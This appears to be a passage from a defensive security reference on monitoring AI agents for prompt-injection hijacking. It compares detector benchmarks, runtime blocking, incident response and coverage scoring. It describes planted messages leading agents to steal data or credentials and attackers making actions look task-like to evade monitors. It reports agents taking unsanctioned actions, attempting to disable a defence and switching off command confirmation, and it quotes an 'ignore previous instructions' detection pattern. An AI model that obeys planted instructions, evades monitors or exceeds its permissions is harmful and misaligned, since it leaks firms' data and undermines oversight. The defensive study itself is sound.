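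AgentDrift may somewhat overstate the problem in practice, because its five domains share no tools. In tests that held out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the detector with tool counts did not consistently perform worse than the one without them.

### From one benchmark to the other

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift could tell hijacked sessions from harmless ones in AgentDojo. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, and guessing would produce about 0.5. The detector that used tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the harmless ones.

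The same designs could do the task when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on part of AgentDojo and tested them on the rest, with AUROCs from 0.741 to 0.996. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of success, and one is synthetic while the other contains recorded runs. It isn't clear from the experiment which of these differences made the transfer fail.

AlignmentCheck did much better, even without training on either benchmark for this study. Abbasi and colleagues used Meta's prompt with two language models and gave them only the user's request and the agent's tool calls, without the tool outputs. On AgentDojo, the AUROC was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

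Despite these rankings, most alerts from AlignmentCheck's own rule would be false if 2% of sessions were attacks. The rule flags a session if the model flags any step in it. With Llama, it caught 90.0% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions but also flagged 17.3% of the harmless ones, so its precision would be 0.096. With Claude, precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift, where the rule flagged 31.3% of the harmless sessions. Testing on only one of these benchmarks would therefore have given a team a very different estimate of the monitor's precision than testing on the other.

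The figure of 0.320 is also quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591. It depends on about 15 flagged sessions among AgentDojo's 392 harmless ones. Some of these were flagged only because Claude refused to answer, and the software treats a missing answer as an objection. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

AlignmentCheck also flagged fewer attacks that had failed. With Claude, it flagged 6.3% of 4,987 unsuccessful attacks in AgentDojo, compared with 30.8% for the word-based detector trained on AgentDojo. This is consistent with AlignmentCheck responding to what the agent did rather than what it read. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it and may have adjusted it for that benchmark.

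An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to make the agent's actions look like part of the user's task. Abbasi and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, so their recall figures are probably optimistic for every detector. The recorded runs also used older models. Newer agents resist more attacks and may take different steps when one succeeds, so the recall and false-positive rates may not hold for them.

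### Why DriftNet and Agent-Sentry look so much better

DriftNet has an F1 score of 0.983, and Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks on its own benchmark while wrongly stopping 3.6% of harmless sessions. These results seem inconsistent with the poor precision above, so the table compares them on the same basis. The alert counts assume 10 hijackings in 10,000 sessions. These counts, and any precision figures that were not published, were calculated from each detector's published rates.

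| Detector and test data | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 10 | 148 | 58% |
| Agent-Sentry, its own benchmark | 96.8% | 3.6% | 10 | 360 | 35% |
| Agent-Sentry, original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks | 90.9% | 35.6% | 9 | 3,556 | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 9 | 380 | 32% |
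| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 9 | 3,127 | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9 | 1,728 | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 8 | 2,208 | 7% |
| Tool counts and behaviour, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 8 | 1,918 | 8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the attack rate. Hijacked sessions made up 45% of DriftNet's test set, so the 14 false alerts among 777 had little effect on precision. At 10 hijackings in 10,000 sessions, the same detector would have a precision of about 6%. That is still far better than 0.4%, and a large SOC could manage 158 alerts a day.

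The rest seems to depend on how closely the test data resembles the training data. DriftNet's training and test sessions came from the same generator, though Pinjari and Saint-Germain made sure the two sets shared no task templates. They say their results establish nothing about other generators or real traffic. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, a rebuilt version of DriftNet had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift and 0.481 on AgentDojo. Training it on AgentDojo raised the AgentDojo score to 0.956. Unlike the rebuilt version, the original also reads the agent's reasoning, so it might transfer better, but nobody has shown that it does.

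Agent-Sentry had a milder version of the same failure in its own evaluation. Sequeira and Iqbal trained the system on their own benchmark, then ran it on the original tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it allowed only 64.4% of harmless sessions, and just 45.5% for the shopping agent. One reason is that users phrase their requests differently in the two sets of tasks. In the new benchmark they often name the account or recipient themselves, while in the original tasks they tell the agent to read a file and pay the bill, so the account number comes from an untrusted source even when nothing is wrong. Sequeira and Iqbal consider requests that name the account or recipient more realistic. A firm could check this by counting how often such requests appear in its own logs.

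The strong and weak results are compatible if trained detectors work well on sessions like those they learned from and poorly on others. Researchers could test this by running the published DriftNet model on sessions from other generators and on real agents. They could also build pairs of benchmarks that differ in one respect, such as the tools or the style of attack. If a detector trained on one firm's sessions kept a low false-positive rate there for several months, the benchmark transfer failures would matter much less to that firm.

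Such a trial would need more harmless sessions than most of these test sets contain. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.08%, a team would have to run about 3,900 harmless sessions without a false alert. DriftNet's test had 947 sessions without a successful hijacking, and AgentDojo's recorded runs supplied only 392. A detector that made no mistakes on either set might still raise more false alerts than true ones in the worked case.

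### Thresholds, alert budgets and combined signals

As with a text classifier, a team should first run a trace detector on its own sessions without sending alerts to analysts. It should repeat this test after adding tools or changing the agent's model. The team can easily calculate tool coverage from the agents' logs and use a sharp fall as a reminder to test again.

The team can then set the threshold according to how many alerts analysts have time to review. If they can review 50 a day and there are 10,000 sessions, the detector can flag the 0.5% it ranks as most suspicious. With 10 hijackings a day, precision can't exceed 20%, even if the detector flags all 10. The team can estimate what share it would catch by planting malicious messages in a test mailbox and checking how many of the sessions they hijack rank in the top 0.5%.

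An alert budget limits the workload but doesn't improve a poor ranking. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions from a domain the detector hadn't seen, to return the number of alerts to its earlier level. For the detector with tool counts, the average false-positive rate fell from over 50% in every domain to between 22% and 31%. But after the reset, the neural network that uses tool order caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

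For some detectors, changing the alert threshold would also do little to reduce errors. DriftNet gave 12 of its 14 false alerts a probability above 0.99, and 11 of the 12 attacks it missed a probability below 0.12. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would remove only two false alerts, and no sensible reduction would catch most of the missed attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend recalibrating the scores on separate data before using them to rank alerts.

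Combining two different signals can help more than adjusting either one. In an invented example, the sequence rule for the mail assistant fires on 90% of hijacked sessions and 2% of harmless ones. A second check fires on 88.3% and 3.8%, the rates AlignmentCheck achieved with Claude on AgentDojo. If the two made mistakes independently, both would fire on 79% of hijacked sessions and 0.076% of harmless ones. With 10 hijacked sessions in 10,000, there would be about 8 true and 8 false alerts, so about half would be true.

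Real signals are rarely independent. For example, an employee who gives the assistant a vague instruction to answer a new customer might set off both the rule and the language model. If the model flagged 19% of the harmless sessions that the rule had already flagged, instead of 3.8%, there would be 38 false alerts and precision would fall to about 17%. That would still be much higher than the precision of either signal alone, but the combination would miss about two hijackings in ten.

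The best signals to combine are therefore those that use different evidence. Running the same prompt on two language models would add less, because their verdicts tend to agree. In Abbasi and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, the verdicts of Llama and Claude had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The mail server's log, a decoy customer record or a missing approval would give the analyst information that neither model could infer from the tool calls.

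Sequeira and Iqbal combine several checks in Agent-Sentry mainly because hostile text can manipulate a language model that acts as the only judge. Combining checks also keeps the system fast, since only 3.1% of actions reach the language model. With a carefully tuned prompt, the language model alone did about as well as the full system on their own benchmark. It allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 95.4% of attacks, compared with 96.4% and 96.8% for the full system. With an untuned prompt, the same model allowed only 82.0% of harmless sessions and blocked 75.5% of attacks. A team that relies on a language model, whether alone or alongside other checks, should test each change to the prompt as it would test a change to a detection rule.

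## Can an alert come in time to limit the harm?

An alert can stop a theft only if software acts on it before the harmful tool call runs, because an agent usually finishes long before an analyst opens the alert. Automatic blocking has stopped many attacks in tests, but it interrupts somebody's work when the alarm is false. Later alerts are still useful because analysts can replace stolen credentials and keep the attacker's planted message from redirecting other sessions.

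### Three times to check

If each step takes the mail assistant five seconds, it would send the price list ten seconds after opening the outsider's message. An analyst who needs five minutes per alert would be too late even if no other alerts were waiting.

A detector that reviews finished sessions doesn't slow the agent down, and its false alarms take up only analysts' time. But if it runs only at night, a planted message that redirects one employee's assistant could redirect others all day before the detector runs.

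An alert during a session can help when the session is long. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for hours, which would have given responders time to act. The theft of the price list takes seconds, so only an automatic response could interrupt it.

To prevent a harmful call, software has to hold calls until it has judged them, which delays harmless calls too. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured a delay of 0.2 to 0.9 seconds per step for a language model acting as judge, depending on its prompt. Over the paper's average session of 12.7 steps, that adds roughly 2 to 11 seconds.

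| Time of check | Delay for the agent | Cost of a false alarm | Harm it can still limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the session | None | An analyst's time | Hijackings of other sessions, use of stolen credentials |
| During the session | None | An analyst's time, or a stopped session if the response is automatic | Later steps in the same session |
| Before a call runs | A wait for each checked call | Interrupted work | The call itself |

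### How early do detectors fire?

StepShield, published in January 2026, contains 9,429 sessions of coding agents. Some are "rogue", meaning that the agent departs from its task in a harmful way, such as copying credentials to an outside server. The researchers collected 127 incident patterns from their own work, vulnerability databases and incident reports. They had language models write sessions based on these patterns, and specified which violation the agent would commit and at which step. Because the sessions were written by models rather than recorded from hijacked agents, the results apply to hijacked agents only if those agents behave similarly.

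Each rogue session has a label on its first harmful step. The early intervention rate is the share of *detected* rogue sessions in which the first alert comes at that step or up to three steps later. Earlier alerts get no credit, because the agent hadn't yet done anything wrong. The detectors receive each action before it runs, so an alert at the first harmful step could prevent that step.

The main test used 108 rogue sessions and 108 harmless ones. The last column is recall times the early intervention rate, which gives the share of all rogue sessions caught early.

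| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Caught early, of all rogue sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | 85% |
| Pattern matcher, 847 expressions | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Fixed constraints, 23 categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | 2% |
| Pattern matcher, then judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | 30% |

The pattern matcher's recall looks respectable, but its first alert came an average of five steps before the first harmful step. Choosing a random step in every session would have produced an early intervention rate of 24%. Combining the pattern matcher with the judge cut the cost of model calls by about 74%, but the pattern matcher still classified most steps and made many of the same mistakes.

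Felicia and colleagues tested one general collection of patterns and one set of constraints, which is too little to support their conclusion that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight. A rule written for a particular agent, such as the mail assistant's sequence rule, might do much better. Their scoring also counts only the first alert. This is fair for a system that stops the session at that point, but a SOC that only logs alerts would still receive the later, correct ones.

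The judge's published precision of 0.60 depends on 8.1% of sessions being rogue. If only 1% were rogue, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.15. If a firm ran 10,000 sessions a day and 10 were hijacked, precision would be below 0.02. Letting the judge stop sessions would then catch eight or nine hijackings early each day and interrupt about 560 harmless sessions.

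Even those rates may be optimistic. On a larger set of 1,278 sessions, the judge had a recall of 62%, a false-positive rate of 36.4% and an early intervention rate of 59%, so it caught about 37% of the rogue sessions early. Felicia and colleagues consider this set biased because its harmless sessions came from the templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made those sessions artificially hard for the judge. That could explain the extra false alarms, but not the lower recall, which depends only on the rogue sessions.

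Another model, o4-mini, had a false-positive rate of 0.9% in the main test, with 88% recall and an early intervention rate of 97%. If those rates held, about half its alerts would be correct at a 1% attack rate. But the 0.9% comes from one false alarm in 108 sessions, so the true rate could be as high as 5%.

Three steps can also be too long to wait for an alert. That may be soon enough for software to limit the damage from an agent that is slowly deleting files, but a mail assistant can find and send a price list in two steps. On the larger set, the judge's early intervention rate fell from 59% to 34% when the alert had to come within one step. In the main test, the rate was 78% for data theft, one of the two hardest categories, and 100% for destructive actions.

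### Holding an action in the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a system that blocks an agent's actions in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open files, start other programs and connect to servers, so Argus can check these actions however the attacker words the instructions. It does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel.

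Argus first records the user's request, accepting only text from a trusted input such as the user's terminal. A language model then lists the files and servers named in the request and what the user wants done with each. Text in a web page or email can't add to this list.

When the agent tries to do something the list doesn't obviously allow, Argus checks it in up to three layers:

1. An exact check compares the file name with those in the request.
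2. A structural check works out which file or server the action would really affect, for example by following shortcuts, and looks up its permissions.
3. A separate language model reads the request and a record of the action, and judges whether they are consistent. It can authorise the action only with a confidence of at least 0.7.

Argus holds actions that could cause harm outside the task, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file that existed before the session, but lets other actions, such as reading files, go ahead. In an example from Kashyap and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and planted text makes the agent read a cloud credential and try to upload it. Argus allows the read but marks every process that could have received the credential. When one of them tries to connect to an outside server, Argus holds the connection and kills the process,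 so the credential never leaves the computer.

The rest of the session continues, and the agent can try another way to finish the user's task. Stopping the session would discard the user's work and let an attacker force restarts at will, but Argus stops the session after ten interventions.

The researchers tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, using real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if they found direct evidence in any run that it had worked, such as a file or network connection the attack was meant to create. An attack still counted if Argus raised an alert afterwards, because the harm had already happened. Ignoring the alerts also meant that the measure of success didn't depend on Argus's own output.

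| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False-positive rate | Tasks completed with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 97.6% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 is slightly smaller than it looks. The breakdown by attack type shows that its 38.9% rate with Argus includes 15 failed attempts to disable Argus, which the 97.3% leaves out. Without them, the 38.9% would be 44.1%. The false-positive rates are also uncertain, because a system with no false alarms in 43 scenarios could still have a true rate of about 7%.

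Argus was best at stopping attacks that ran unexpected commands or stole credentials. It was much weaker against instructions planted in files, web pages and search results, where it protected GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 in only 20% to 47% of scenarios. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use file reads, searches and web requests, which are also part of normal work.

The mail assistant's theft would probably be even harder to catch. If the assistant sends all its mail through one approved service, the connection looks the same at the kernel level whether the recipient is a colleague or an attacker. Argus also runs only on Linux and tracks a single agent's processes, so a firm couldn't install it to monitor an assistant hosted by another company. The paper's overhead figure of 21 milliseconds is the time needed to attach Argus to an agent, not the time an action waits for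 the language model's verdict.

### What an analyst needs

The record Argus gives its language model is also a good starting point for a human analyst. It includes the user's request, the attempted action and its target, the programs that led to the action, and any sensitive files the session had opened. An alert about the mail assistant should also include the logged arguments, outside messages and approvals, the assistant's entry in the agent inventory, and any recent changes to its memory or configuration. Above all, the analyst needs to know whether the call completed.

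If software blocked the email with the price list, the most urgent job is to find the planted message and check who else received it. If the email went out, responders need to contain the leak before they do that.

Some of the information responders need takes too long to collect during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises teams to catalogue a system's service accounts, keys and tokens beforehand and to map its data flows. He also recommends a decision tree that covers what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

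In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more formal advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to firms that deploy them. Its definition of a "control incident" covers uninstructed actions. A footnote excludes prompt injection because a hijacked agent is following someone's instructions, so the guidance applies to hijacking only by analogy.

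Much of the preparation would still be the same. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend agreed severity criteria, regular drills and a way to stop an agent quickly. They also recommend a written policy that matches defined scenarios with responses, so that software can carry out some responses automatically. Under such a policy, the mail assistant's sequence rule could pause a session at three in the morning without a manager's approval. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also called for faster containment and advance authorization in its December guidance on AI-driven intrusions.

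### Containing a hijacked agent

After confirming a hijacking, the SOC should stop the whole session, because the attacker's text is still in the model's input. Letting the agent continue, as Argus does, makes more sense after an automatic block that nobody has investigated yet. If possible, responders should save the trace and a copy of the agent's memory before shutting the agent down.

They then need to revoke the agent's tokens, the digital keys that give it access to mail and other services. In the mail assistant's case, the attacker never held a token, so this step only prevents further misuse of the agent. If the agent read other credentials, the firm has to replace those too. Several systems can accept the same authority, and Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, warns that defenders can revoke a token or disable an account and still leave an attacker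 with working access elsewhere. Responders should therefore check that the old credentials no longer work, which would also catch a mistake like Cline's deletion of the wrong token.

Responders also need to check the agent's memory and configuration, because a poisoned memory note could redirect the next session even after the firm has replaced every token. They can compare the agent's settings with a known good copy and remove memory entries from the affected session. If the memory doesn't record where its entries came from, restoring an earlier copy is safer than trying to pick out the bad ones.

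Finally, the SOC has to trace what the agent sent. The mail server's log lists the recipients and attachments, including any that a malicious tool secretly added. Searching other mailboxes for the planted message shows which assistants may have read it. The firm may also have to warn customers whose data leaked. The agencies' guidance includes coordination with affected parties, but Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims exposed.

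Under the guidance, organisations should also verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For the mail assistant, responders could remove the planted message from every mailbox, then run the repaired assistant on a copy in a test mailbox.

### Would it be better to limit the agent?

It may seem better to work on limiting what agents can do than on detecting attacks. If an agent that has read an outsider's message can't send private data to a new address, the theft fails whether or not a detector notices the message. Setting this limit also doesn't require estimating how rare attacks are, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording an email.

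Tests of agents with no attacker involved support the case for limits. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge at the UK AI Security Institute. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, without having to escape their test environment. Bhushan attributes this to the agents being able to do more than anyone had meant to authorise. The US agencies likewise recommend giving agents only the access their tasks require and, where possible, a strict list of permitted network destinations.

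Strict limits can make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a research design, replaces the usual tool-calling loop with a program that tracks where data came from and checks each tool call against a policy. Kashyap and colleagues, who developed another defence called Argus, tested both with GPT-5.1. Agents completed 77.0% of tasks under CaMeL, compared with 98.4% without a defence. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and Argus stopped 61.1%. The test is weak evidence of how much CaMeL can prevent, because Argus's developers ran it and some attacks put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which neither system is meant to distrust. But the loss of usefulness is large enough to explain why a firm might hesitate to adopt CaMeL.

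Firms also can't apply such limits everywhere. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the part of the agent that manages tool calls, which a customer of a hosted assistant can't do. A large firm is likely to have some agents with strict limits, some with weak ones and a few that the security team hasn't found.

Limits can fail as well. Kashyap and colleagues cite a flaw in GitHub Copilot's agent mode that let planted instructions make the agent edit a settings file to turn off command confirmation. The agent could then run the attacker's command without asking. A rule that flagged changes to that setting could have caught the attack. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, which is another reason to check that limits still work.

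Limits are probably most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending confidential files outside the firm. The mail assistant could ask the employee before it sends one to a new recipient. If 2% of 10,000 daily sessions triggered the question, employees would answer about 200 a day in total, each in a few seconds and usually knowing what they had asked for. Some would stop reading the questions, as users who choose "Always Allow" already do, so the SOC would still need to review approvals. It could also add a rule that alerts when a confidential file reaches a new recipient with no recorded approval. A match would mean that the limit had failed or that its log was incomplete, so the SOC wouldn't have to infer anyone's intent.

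## How should detection coverage for agents be measured?

The best way to measure coverage is to stage attacks on a test copy of the firm's agents and count how many of the attacks raise an alert. Most teams instead calculate the share of catalogued techniques that have at least one rule. This is much easier, but the share can reach 100% while the rules miss most hijackings. *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026), a MITRE project from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, offers a better method for ordinary computers, which counts the different ways of carrying out each technique. Its log mappings are for Windows, so a team applying the method to agents has to do much of the groundwork itself.

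### What a green cell means

Security teams often present their coverage as a heatmap, a grid with one cell for each ATT&CK technique. In the heatmaps that the software company TeskaLabs (2026) publishes for its rule library, a cell is green if at least one rule maps to the technique, and darker if more rules do. The share of green cells is the *mapping coverage*. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) uses the same kind of count to compare four public rule collections, including Sigma's and Elastic's. Mapping rules to techniques makes it quick to find existing rules for a technique.

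Mapping coverage overstates protection because one narrow rule is enough to mark a technique as covered. The certutil rule would mark Obfuscated Files or Information as covered, although an attacker can disguise a file with many other programs.

Sigma's rule collection has the same problem. *Welcome to my sigma redcannary cover project*, a public list by frack113, compares the rules with Atomic Red Team, which Red Canary describes as an open-source library of simple tests that any security team can run. Several tests compress data as an attacker would before stealing it. The list shows a Sigma rule for the tests that use WinZip, RAR and 7-Zip on Windows, but none for gzip or for AES-256 encryption on Linux and macOS. On a heatmap, the Windows rules alone would make the technique look covered.

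A rule can also fail to work at all. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on 14,652 detections that the security vendor Conifers assessed across its customers. In the average organisation, 47% needed attention. Some had faulty logic, such as a condition that could never be true. Others read a log that had stopped arriving, or searched a table that didn't contain the right events. A coverage dashboard still showed all of them as deployed.

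The 47% also includes duplicates and rules that produce too many alerts, so it isn't the share of rules that miss attacks. Conifers argues for using AI to fix these problems, which gives it a commercial reason to find many of them. But the faults are ordinary, and the certutil rule could have any of them without its cell changing colour.

### Implementation coverage and detection quality

Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes counting implementations instead of techniques. An implementation is a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, defined by the steps it takes and the parts of the system it has to touch. For example, an attacker can create the same scheduled task on Windows with PowerShell, with the command-line program schtasks.exe, or by changing the Registry directly, and each method leaves different logs.

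*Implementation coverage* is the share of a technique's known implementations that the rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its coverage is 2/8, although a heatmap would show the technique as green.

To get the denominator, the MITRE team built a catalogue of steps from ATT&CK's descriptions, its examples of real attacks and the Atomic Red Team tests, using a language model for much of the work of breaking this material down. For each step, the team recorded which fields in two Windows log sources, Sysmon and Windows Security, would reveal it. A program called the Detection Coverage Calculator then identifies the fields that a set of Sigma rules depends on and calculates the coverage.

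The calculator also scores *detection quality*, which has two parts. *Robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal a rule uses. *Precision* here means how well the signal distinguishes malicious from normal activity. The calculator takes both values from a "dictionary" of standard scores for each log source and field, so nobody has to judge every rule by hand.

Robustness has been part of the project since 2023. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* explains the scoring grid, in which higher rows contain signals that are harder for an attacker to change. The level names below come from the Center's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), and the examples are illustrations for a scheduled task.

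| Level | What the signal depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ephemeral values | The hash of the program that the task will run |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brought, or activity outside the network boundary | An option that only the attacker's own tool uses |
| 3 | A tool already on the machine, or activity inside the boundary | An option of schtasks.exe |
| 4 | Some implementations of the technique | A record that several methods leave |
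| 5 | The technique itself | A record that every method leaves |

The grid's columns rank records by their source. For activity on a computer, the order is applications, then user mode, where ordinary programs run, then the kernel. Kernel records are harder for an attacker to tamper with than an application's own log.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies the Center's new measures to 144 existing Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs, and concludes that ATT&CK mappings alone don't reveal the depth or quality of coverage. A follow-up in the Center's *Blog Posts* reaches a similar conclusion for the methods of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. High coverage of the group's techniques could hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

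Implementation coverage is more informative than a heatmap, but it gives every implementation the same weight, even if attackers use one of them nearly all the time. The catalogue also contains only known implementations, so a score of 2/8 may really be 2/10.

The calculator analyses only the text of a rule, so it can't show whether the log the rule needs is still reaching the SIEM. Several of the faults that Conifers found would not affect the score for this reason. A standard precision value also doesn't account for local conditions. The same field, "email to a new recipient", is a much noisier signal in a sales department than in a payroll office. The score is good for finding gaps, but a team still has to run attacks and normal traffic through its rules to measure their actual recall and precision.

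### Why the denominator is harder for agents

A team could apply the same method to ATLAS's techniques for agents, but it would need its own list of implementations and a mapping from each step to the fields in its agents' traces. This list would be less stable than one for Windows.

A team's coverage percentage can change even when its rules do not, because ATLAS has a new release every month. Suppose a team has rules for 40 of the 50 techniques it considers relevant, or 80%. If the next release adds four relevant techniques, coverage falls to 40 of 54, or 74%. Merging two techniques could raise the figure just as arbitrarily. A team should therefore state the framework's version alongside any percentage it publishes, and recalculate the old figure with the new list if it wants to see a trend.

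A bigger problem is that every agent has its own tools. Attackers can create a scheduled task in largely the same ways on any Windows computer, so one catalogue of these methods can serve many firms. But the ways to steal a price list through an assistant depend on what the firm has connected to it.

The original mail assistant can read, search and send mail. If we ignore its memory, the theft has only one basic path: the instruction arrives by email, the data comes from the mailbox, and the stolen file leaves by email. The sequence rule detects that path, so its implementation coverage is 1/1.

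Now suppose the firm gives the assistant access to shared files and the calendar. An outsider's instruction can arrive in an email, a shared file or a calendar invitation. The data can come from the mailbox or the shared files, and it can leave by email, through a link to a shared file, or in an invitation to an outside guest. That makes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths. The sequence rule requires an outside email at the start and an email to a new recipient at the end, so it detects 2 of them. Adding two tools has reduced the rule's coverage from 100% to 11% without any change to the rule.

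Giving the agent a web browser would add one way in and one way out, for a total of 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 paths. Some combinations may be impossible, and others may look so similar in the logs that the team can count them as one. Under Feffer's definition, two paths are separate implementations only if they involve meaningfully different steps.

By the same definition, a reworded message isn't a new implementation if the agent makes the same tool calls. This definition works for the sequence rule, which ignores wording, but not for a phrase rule or a text classifier. For those detectors, a team has to measure recall on a varied sample of messages.

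### Claims of full coverage

Rule sets for agents already advertise high mapping coverage. In May 2026, Agent Threat Rules (ATR) listed rules for all ten categories of OWASP's agentic list and for 78 of the 85 techniques (91.8%) in SAFE-MCP, a catalogue of attacks on systems that use MCP.

One of the project's own examples shows how little a mapping requires. The rule looks for "ignore previous instructions" or "ignore all previous instructions", and it is tagged with both OWASP's Agent Goal Hijack and ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection. A team with no other rules could therefore mark both as covered, even though the rule would miss a supplier's message that asked for the price list without using either phrase.

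The SAFE-MCP figure is also no longer a useful measure of progress. Agent Threat Rules reported covering 78 of 85 techniques in April, when it had 100 rules, and the figure was the same in late May, when it had more than 400. The new rules may well catch more attacks that use those 78 techniques, but mapping coverage doesn't measure that.

ATR's own recall tests are a better guide, and their results vary widely. The rules caught all 182 samples in a test labelled "MITRE ATLAS" and all 56 in one labelled "OWASP LLM Top 10", an older OWASP list. On PINT, a mixed collection of 850 attacks and harmless texts, recall was 63.2%, and on some sets of reworded attacks it was zero. ATLAS and OWASP mainly describe kinds of attack, so the perfect scores depend heavily on the choice of samples and don't mean that ATR detects every attack in either framework.

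ATR publishes its poor results alongside its good ones and lists 64 known ways to evade its rules. A buyer would learn more from checking that list against their own firm's agents than from the 91.8% figure.

Some coverage claims are about mitigation rather than detection. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* says that the company provides "mitigation coverage across all 10 OWASP Agentic AI risks". In one of its examples, someone tricks an invoice agent into emailing sensitive documents outside the firm, and the recommended measures include limiting the agent's permissions. A permission limit may prevent the theft, but a SOC shouldn't count it as a detection, because the limit may produce no alert if it fails.

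### A scorecard for the mail assistant

Scorecards with several measures already exist for ordinary networks. One from SANS separately rates the quality of data sources, the visibility they provide and the coverage of ATT&CK techniques. The Western Australian government's WA SOC likewise asks organisations, in its *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, to assess both the telemetry they collect and the rules they run on it. An agent scorecard also needs to keep these measures separate, and to include results from staged attacks.

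The scorecard below was made for this reference, and all its figures are invented. It describes the firm after the mail assistant gained access to shared files and the calendar.

| Measure | Result | What the firm counted |
|---|---|---|
| Agents inventoried | 18 of 20 (90%) | Agents with an owner and a log destination on record, out of all those in permission records or scan results |
| Sessions with complete traces | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | Sessions whose records include the user's request, the tool arguments and the source of each item read |
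| Techniques mapped | 6 of 6 (100%) | Relevant ATLAS techniques with at least one tagged rule |
| Implementations tested | 6 of 18 (33%) | Paths along which the team has staged the theft |
| Recall on replayed attacks | 24 of 60 (40%) | Successful test hijackings that raised an alert |
| False alerts per 1,000 sessions | 20 | Alerts on real sessions that turned out to be harmless |
| Time to alert | 90 seconds (median) | Time from the harmful tool call to the alert |

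Three rules are enough to turn the firm's whole heatmap green. The firm tagged its phrase rule with LLM Prompt Injection and AI Agent Context Poisoning. It tagged the sequence rule with three techniques, one each for the message's arrival, the search and sending the data out. The third rule detects changed settings and covers Modify AI Agent Configuration.

The rules raised alerts on 24 of the 60 test attacks, so recall is only 40%. The team tested the six paths that begin with an email, using ten differently worded messages on each. The sequence rule caught all 20 attacks on the two paths that also end with an email. On each of the other four paths, the phrase rule caught one message, which contained a stock phrase.

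Even 40% overstates how much the rules detect, because it leaves out 12 of the 18 paths. Those 12 begin with a shared file or a calendar invitation, and none of the three rules would detect a theft along them. If the team had tested each of the 18 paths with ten messages, recall would have been 24 of 180, or 13%. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the row above it.

For the sequence rule, ten messages on one path are closer to one test than to ten, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording. The 60 attacks therefore test only six paths, and another 60 messages on the same paths would make the figure look more certain without testing anything new about the rule.

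The remaining rows show how false alerts and delay limit the usefulness of alerts. Twenty false alerts per 1,000 sessions would be 200 a day at this firm, or nearly 17 hours of work at five minutes each. After 90 seconds, the price list has already left, so an alert at that point can only help with containment.

The firm shouldn't average these rows into one score. The mean of the five percentages is about 71%, which would look respectable in a report to management but doesn't measure anything the firm wants to know.

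### Closing the gaps

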